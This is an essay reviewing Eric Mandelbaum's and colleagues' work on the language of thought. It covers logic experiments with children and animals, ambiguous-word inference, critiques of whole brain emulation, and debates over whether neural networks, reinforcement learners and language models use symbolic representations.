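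Mody and Carey therefore used four cups in two pairs and hid a reward in each pair. If one cup is shown to be empty, its partner certainly holds a reward, while each of the other two only might. Someone who treats each cup as a separate possibility has no reason to prefer the certain one. Children of two and a half failed this version, three-year-olds passed, and five-year-olds did better. Griffin, a grey parrot, chose correctly on nearly every trial of a modified version, in which chance was 33%. Olive baboons had more moderate success.

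Carey still doubts that young children and baboons do this by logic. She and Brian Leahy suggest that the children and baboons imagine one place where a reward could be and treat it as the place where it is. Suppose one reward is in a single cup and another is in one of a pair of cups. A child who has imagined which of the pair holds the second reward will treat both locations as certain and choose between them at random. Many children up to the age of three do choose the single cup only about half the time.

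An experiment by Jan Engelmann and colleagues challenges this idea. A chimpanzee could pull a rope for either of two boxes, one of which held food. The chimpanzees mostly pulled one rope when the boxes were transparent and both when they were opaque, as if they had both possibilities in mind. However, chimpanzees and children under four put a hand under only one exit when a reward drops through a forked tube. Memory load may partly explain the children's behavior. Stephanie Alderete and Fei Xu gave three-year-olds an easier task with transparent gumball machines, and about 90% of the time the children chose the machine that was certain to deliver. Griffin's near-perfect score is the hardest result to explain without logic, but it comes from only one bird.

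Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed 12-month-old infants two objects, such as a snake and a ball, then hid one in a cup without letting them see which. When the snake appeared elsewhere, the infants' pupils widened and they looked toward the object still hidden. Adults reacted the same way as they worked out that the ball was in the cup. Carey's alternative explanation is that infants just match each object they see to one of their object files. But adults show the same reaction, so they would presumably be doing this too, even though they can reason it out.

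### Bad logic, young infants and useful models

Lupyan argues that if logical operators underlay everyday thought, people would be much better at logic. Children under about five have trouble learning categories based on even the simplest rules, and adults struggle with "one or the other but not both". He also doubts role-filler independence. He and Lilia Rissman gave people a nonverbal task of sorting items by who was acting on whom, and about 40% did not find the principle in the time allowed. The others were influenced by how typical an agent each figure was.

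In their reply, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that people make systematic errors but attribute many of them to how the mind organizes beliefs, not to the format of the beliefs. Fragmented storage, for example, could keep someone from putting two premises together. They don't address the result about agents. Their original article has a stronger answer on logic. In several experiments, people had only to judge whether a conclusion was believable. They were slower to reject "penguins fly" when it followed from "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds" than when it didn't follow from the premises. People remained sensitive to validity while holding something else in memory, so this sensitivity can't depend wholly on deliberate effort.

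Xu objects that infants' early object representations are not sentence-like, and she thinks learning words may be what changes them. In 1996 she and Carey showed babies a duck and a ball emerging one at a time from behind a screen. The 12-month-olds expected two objects, but the 10-month-olds didn't. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues cite a later study in which four-month-olds passed a similar test after seeing what the objects were for, such as a marker being used to draw. The younger babies in 1996 may therefore have had the information but failed to use it.

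After Xu questioned the details of this evidence, they conceded that it isn't decisive for categories such as "knife" before 12 months. They see promise in brain recordings from 12-month-olds who had learned new categories without hearing names for them. The recordings showed a response when an object changed category, but not when it changed within one. But babies of that age have heard many other words, so Xu can still argue that language plays a role.

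Roskies and Allen (2023), in the commentary *Language-of-thought hypothesis: Wrong, but sometimes useful?*, object more generally that a model can be useful without describing the mechanism. Few people think that brains calculate with Bayes' rule, even where the rule predicts behavior well. Roskies and Allen also think that the six properties are too loose. In Anne Treisman's theory of attention, the visual system registers features such as color on separate maps, and attention joins the features found at the same place. Joining them looks rather like applying predicates to an object, but the theory isn't especially language-like.

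Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that joining features doesn't guarantee that they stay separable afterwards. Researchers once thought that visual memory stored an object's features as a bundle. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that if this had been right, there would be no support for sentence-like object files. This is a good answer for vision, but it is harder to say what would count against the hypothesis as a whole, partly because they are unsure whether the six properties are what makes something a language of thought or only symptoms of a deeper mechanism.

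### How many languages?

The loose definition allows for different kinds of languages of thought. In their 2022 letter, Mandelbaum and twelve coauthors expanded on Porot's idea that there are many such languages, and suggested that one person may have several. Human vision can represent something as colored but perhaps not as democratic, and there is little sign that it uses tense or negation. The system that controls movement might have predicates and arguments but no logical operators. Some insects draw inferences, but these are so simple that the insects' symbols and rules could be very different from ours.

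Nobody knows whether any other species has quantifiers, or whether recursion, which lets a thought contain another thought of the same kind, is basic to human thinking or confined to a few processes. If distant species turn out to have similar languages of thought, they may have inherited them from a common ancestor or evolved them separately because they are useful. The thirteen authors think that experiments can make progress on such questions. For now, the term "language of thought" may cover systems that have little in common.

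### Smoothies under three hours

Fodor held that the symbols people think with refer to things in the world. *Polysemy and Inference* (Schwartz, Pion and colleagues, 2025), which Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn co-wrote, tested a related assumption with ambiguous words. "Bat" has two unrelated meanings, while "breakfast" has two related senses, a meal and an occasion. People might store the two senses of "breakfast" separately, as they do the meanings of "bat", or they might have a general concept BREAKFAST that leaves the sense open.

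If people can reason with the general concept, they should be tempted to argue that since all breakfasts are under three hours and some smoothies are breakfasts, some smoothies are under three hours. They should be less tempted to argue that since all bats share a common ancestor and some sporting goods are bats, some sporting goods share a common ancestor.

Forty people first judged whether possible conclusions were true, without seeing the premises. The researchers then chose 12 arguments of each kind so that their conclusions were equally believable on average, with people calling them true 31% of the time. Another 28 people read the full arguments one line at a time and said whether each conclusion followed. They accepted 65% of the "breakfast" arguments and 48% of the "bat" arguments, compared with 91% of valid arguments without ambiguous words and 46% of invalid ones.

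The last figure would not surprise Lupyan, but poor logic in general doesn't explain why people found the "breakfast" arguments more convincing than the "bat" ones. The difference appeared in three of the four argument forms, and the fourth used only three "breakfast"-type words. The researchers didn't check whether the premises were equally plausible. Closely related meanings may also be enough to mislead people, even without a shared concept. The researchers plan to test this with pairs of different words, such as "salt" and "pepper". A follow-up preprint, *The Uncommon Sense Effect*, reports three experiments with 158 participants.

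In an October 2025 talk, *Reasoning without Reference*, Schwartz and Pion rejected the standard picture, in which people reason with concepts that fix what they refer to. If they are right, people can apply a rule of inference to BREAKFAST before settling which sense they mean. This fits well with the idea that inference follows the form of thoughts, but it means giving up Fodor's assumption that the symbols people reason with also pick out things in the world.

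## Neural networks, whole brain emulation and language models

If thinking consists of operations on mental symbols, as Mandelbaum holds, a computer could in principle carry out the same operations. But in *Everything and More* (2022), he argued that copying a human brain in software is a less promising route to superintelligence, or to immortality, than its advocates believe.

### Copying a brain

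In whole brain emulation, engineers would build a software model of someone's brain and run it on other hardware. If the model worked the way the brain did, it should have the same memories, personality and intelligence. The attraction is that engineers would need to understand only the brain's parts and how they interact, not how they produce thought, much as someone can copy out a book in a language she can't read. Anders Sandberg estimated in 2014 that there was a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. People could then put huge numbers of cheap, fast minds to work on inventing something smarter, and perhaps live on as software themselves.

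The natural blueprint for emulating a brain is its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. Researchers published one for the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but Mandelbaum wrote in 2022 that scientists still had little idea what their connections did.

Mandelbaum grants at the start that everything mental is physical. He also sets aside the idea that thinking depends on having a body, or on tools such as a phone, because anyone who could copy a brain could presumably give the copy some inputs, outputs and objects to use. He is concerned with how much detail the copy would need.

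A connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and many other chemicals that change how neurons behave. Some can switch an entire circuit on or off, and in *C. elegans* these chemicals affect every neuron and synapse. Mandelbaum quotes two supporters of connectome research, Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, who accept that drugs can quickly make someone sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the connectome. If they are right, the same wiring can produce very different psychological states.

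This is convincing against anyone who thinks that wiring is enough. But the definition that Mandelbaum quotes from Sandberg and Bostrom calls for a model with all the relevant properties of the brain, which could include its chemistry. He answers that each extra level of detail reduces the plan's main advantage. Engineers would have to record and understand more, and if they had to copy the brain molecule by molecule, they wouldn't be able to do it soon. He doesn't show that they would have to go that far. A model that included the chemical state of each synapse would need much more data than a wiring diagram, but much less than a list of molecules.

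Whether software could be conscious is a separate question. According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Software could meet either condition. But Ned Block defends the theory that consciousness depends on the particular biological machinery of brains. If he is right, even an excellent software copy of a brain might not be conscious.

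Some of Block's evidence comes from a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue given after the letters vanished told them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four in total. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for report. The experiment doesn't establish this by itself, since the cue might make people conscious of letters they had registered only unconsciously. Mandelbaum says that the biological theory is one of the few still in contention and that it would rule out conscious uploads, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

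### Uploads that want nothing

Mandelbaum thinks that even someone who only wants superintelligence should care whether uploads are conscious. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no desires, and without desires it would do nothing on its own. Many philosophers also think that a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to cause action. On that view, an upload without desires would have no beliefs either, and so no premises to reason from. Such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control. Their makers could not easily give them goals, because the point of copying a brain was to avoid having to understand it.

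Mandelbaum adds an argument that he calls exotic. Evidence against our beliefs hurts, and this sets off the psychological immune system described earlier. Some hold that this is part of what makes a state a belief (he cites his own survey with Porot). If so, an upload that could not be hurt would have no beliefs.

These arguments are weaker than the one about chemistry. If engineers copied everything that makes a person get up and look for food, the upload would pursue its goals whether or not it felt anything. To show that it would sit idle, Mandelbaum would have to show that feelings affect behavior in a way no software could reproduce, and the biological theory doesn't imply that. A copy made from wiring alone might well lack motivation, but that would be because it lacked dopamine, which the argument about chemistry already covers.

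His argument about immortality is more persuasive. Many people think of themselves as energetic or patient, and those traits seem to depend partly on what the connectome leaves out. Mandelbaum asks whether a copy would be you if you were full of energy and it was "a sickly sloth". He doesn't take a position on what personal identity is or say that uploading is impossible, but he thinks we should call it cloning if it turns out to require hardware just like ours.

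*J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, identifies three main claims in Mandelbaum's article and calls two of them true but long known and the third false. It also points out that the abstract ranks emulation no higher than other routes to superintelligence, although the article doesn't discuss those routes. This complaint is fair, and it matters more now that neural networks have advanced so much faster than emulation.

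### Circles with jagged edges

A deep neural network has many layers of simple connected units and learns the strengths of the connections from data. By 2022, many people took the success of these networks as evidence that minds don't need a language of thought. In "The Best Game in Town", Mandelbaum and his coauthors replied that a system can perform well on a task without having the competence that people use to do it.

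In one study they cite, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked people to pick the odd shape out of a group. The participants were French adults, French kindergartners, and Himba adults with no formal education and no words for geometric shapes. A model that encoded each shape as a list of geometric properties matched their performance better than several neural networks did. The Himba result is especially useful because people without names for shapes can't be solving the task by naming them.

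Nicholas Baker and colleagues trained three image-recognition networks to tell circles from squares. The networks then classified circles made of small jagged edges as squares, and squares made of small curves as circles, so they were apparently relying on local edges rather than overall shape. Another group compared 29 networks and found that the better a network was at classifying images, the less its hierarchy of processing resembled that of human vision. Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman found that DALL-E 2, which generates images from text, could not reliably distinguish "a spoon in a cup" from "a cup on a spoon".

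These results are old by the standards of the field. Baker's three networks date from 2015 or earlier, and image generators have improved a great deal since DALL-E 2. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expected this kind of change. They made no claim about what networks could never do, said they didn't know what the field would look like even a year later, and suggested that newer designs might avoid some of the failures.

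Mandelbaum and his coauthors also claim that, however well networks come to perform, they won't share the competence of human vision unless they represent objects and relations in a language-like way. A network could therefore draw a perfect picture of a spoon in a cup without refuting the claim. It would be more informative to check whether networks make the errors that the researchers cite as evidence of language-like representation in people, such as giving one object's color to another.

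### Could a network have a language of thought?

Fodor and Pylyshyn said in 1988 that a neural network might implement a language of thought, as a computer's circuits implement a program. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree. But David Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses* (2023), argued that this description is misleading because it treats two claims as one.

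Chalmers accepts the claim that thoughts have sentence-like structure, so that BIDEN and PRESIDENT combine in the thought that Biden is president, and he thinks most of his colleagues do too. He rejects a second claim, which he attributes to Fodor, that the mind computes with these symbols directly, so that the smallest units of meaning are also the smallest units of computation. In a typical neural network, BIDEN would be a pattern spread over many units, and the computation would take place among the units. He thinks large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, arguably combine structured representations with this kind of computation.

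Chalmers also defines implementation strictly, so that one program implements another only if the first is a more detailed version of the second, with the same inputs and outputs. He argues that the most interesting networks owe their success to operations that no symbolic program could duplicate, so these networks don't implement symbolic programs. They may be able to combine and separate symbols, but that is a tiny part of what they can do.

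Quilty-Dunn and colleagues answered that combining symbols is itself a computation. They added that much of their evidence is about people using sentence-like representations, for example when the logical form of an argument affects how fast someone judges its conclusion. This evidence is a good reason to think that some mental computation depends on sentence-like structure. It doesn't show that the symbols are the smallest things the mind computes with, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues leave open whether simpler processes underlie them. They may not disagree much with Chalmers on that point.

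Griffiths, Kumar and McCoy worried about inferring mental structures from successful models, since a neural network can learn to generalize like a symbolic Bayesian model without containing that model's symbols. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agreed that a model's success proves little by itself. They put more weight on experiments, such as Sablé-Meyer's on how long people take to memorize shapes.

McGrath, Russin and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of LoTs*, asked whether the six properties constitute a language of thought or are only signs of one. Their subtitle compares this to the difference between a bear and its footprints. If the properties constitute a language of thought, a neural network with all six has one, but if they are signs of some deeper mechanism, the network could still lack that mechanism. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues lean toward the deeper mechanism, but nobody can look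 for it in a network until someone says what it might be.

Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues raised a different objection in *Neither Neural Networks nor the Language of Thought alone*. They accept language-like representations but think researchers can't test for them in isolation. Someone who hears that Alice beat Bart at tug-of-war will infer that Alice is probably stronger and that neither of them was flying at the time, though neither conclusion follows logically. To explain such inferences, Oved and colleagues add a model of how the world usually works. They also tie symbols such as ALICE to procedures for recognizing things, which a neural network could supply.

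Quilty-Dunn and colleagues welcomed the larger system but doubted that concepts are built out of recognition procedures. They distinguished the concept CAT from the features that lead someone to apply it. They called this an in-house dispute, which seems right, since either side could use a neural network to recognize cats.

### Who wronged whom

Mandelbaum returned to neural networks in 2025, when he and Raphaël Millière revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Associationist Theories of Thought*. Many neural networks seem associationist because they learn by adjusting the strengths of connections. The entry therefore has to address the problem of predication, an old difficulty.

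Thinking AUDREY WRONGED MAX is different from thinking MAX WRONGED AUDREY, but the same three ideas are associated in both cases, so association alone doesn't explain the difference. The order in which the ideas come to mind doesn't explain it either, because someone who thinks that Max was wronged by Audrey may think of Max first and still blame Audrey.

Mandelbaum and Millière contrast this with a 2023 result by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who used meta-learning, training networks on many related tasks so that the networks learned how to learn new ones. The networks could then correctly interpret new combinations of familiar elements, much as people do. Mandelbaum and Millière write that such findings challenge the long-standing assumption that networks can't generalize systematically, though researchers still disagree about whether the networks capture what people do.

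The result is a bigger problem for that assumption than for the argument about Audrey and Max, which concerns minds that contain only associations. A trained network may contain more than that. Mandelbaum and Millière say that many believers in symbolic thought take the brain to be an associative network running a symbolic program.

Mandelbaum and Millière treat word learning similarly. Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett asked children for "the chromium tray, not the red one", when the other tray was olive green. All the children handed over the right tray, and more than half remembered the new word later. This is hard to explain if associations build up slowly. In 2025, Wang and colleagues also got networks to learn words from one example, by training them repeatedly on word learning. The networks used only about as much child-directed speech as a child might hear, and had no built-in rules about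 what words can mean. But they needed training specifically on word learning, and Mandelbaum and Millière call this a middle ground.

### Learning from reward

The longest addition to the entry is on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring rewards. It descends from Edward Thorndike's 1911 Law of Effect, the principle that animals repeat what brings satisfaction. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky consulted the behaviorist B. F. Skinner when building one of the first neural-network machines in 1951. The machine had 40 artificial synapses and simulated rats in a maze.

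A rat that has learned that a light predicts a shock doesn't learn that a sound does too if the sound always comes with the light. Simple associationism can't explain this, because the rat experiences the sound and the shock together and so should associate them. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only when something surprises them. The rat already expects the shock when it sees the light, so the shock doesn't surprise it and it learns nothing about the sound.

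Reinforcement learning uses the same idea over time. In temporal-difference learning, a system estimates how much reward it can expect from each situation, and corrects the estimate at every step:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × value of next situation − old value)

Suppose a simulated rat walks from a corridor it values at 2 into one it values at 10, and gets no reward on the way. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, the first corridor's value rises to 2 + 0.5 × (0 + 9 − 2), or 5.5. The rat can therefore learn that it is going the right way before it reaches a reward. Systems can also keep a temporary record of recent situations and assign them credit when a reward arrives. That may help with another problem for associationists, which is that rats can learn to avoid a taste even when the sickness comes up to 12 hours later.

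Some systems store whole episodes and compare each new situation with them, using the same calculation whatever the episodes are about. The philosopher Nicholas Shea sees this as a kind of general-purpose computation that people had thought neural networks lacked. Mandelbaum and Millière point out that it still works by similarity. It isn't inference in Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn's sense, because it doesn't depend on how the parts of a thought fit together.

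Other systems learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined two neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves, and its designers built in the rules of the game. Mandelbaum and Millière conclude that reinforcement learning overcomes some of associationism's main limitations, but only by giving up its original simplicity. Their conclusion is reasonable as history, but an associationist who never cared much about simplicity could accept it and still welcome the results.

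Reinforcement learning also bears on the argument about idle uploads. AlphaGo played to win without feeling anything, as far as anyone knows. Mandelbaum allowed for such cases in a footnote in *Everything and More*, which says that machines can act without motives of their own if their designers give them a function. That exception now covers many useful systems. Engineers might not need an upload to want anything if they could train it with rewards.

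### Language models

Two months after the revised entry appeared, Porot and Mandelbaum took a harder line in their own encyclopedia entry on the language of thought. They mention the remarkable success of large language models and raise the challenge that, if networks can match human performance without a language of thought, perhaps the mind is just a biological network with no symbols. They answer that this misses the point if the language of thought hypothesis is correct, because networks lack the symbolic processes that are fundamental to cognition.

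That answer assumes the hypothesis being challenged. It also fits poorly with their remark, a few lines earlier, that a network could implement a language of thought, since such a network would have the symbolic processes. They presumably mean networks that don't implement one, but then someone has to identify those networks. Mandelbaum and Millière's treatment is more useful because they examine particular results and ask what each kind of training adds to bare association.

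Porot and Mandelbaum also say that networks that mimic people in one domain are often too brittle to carry over to other cognitive processes. This was already a poor description of language models in 2025, when a single model could translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. They could reply that doing many things well doesn't mean doing them the way people do.

Researchers could extend Mandelbaum's account of belief to language models, but the test would be demanding. He rejects the view that believing is just being disposed to act and speak in certain ways, so on his account a model could reliably say true things about Paris without believing them. To show that it did believe them, researchers would have to find representations inside the model that served as premises in its reasoning and combined with something like desires to guide what it did. Anyone persuaded by his argument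 about uploads would also want to know whether a system without feelings can have desires.
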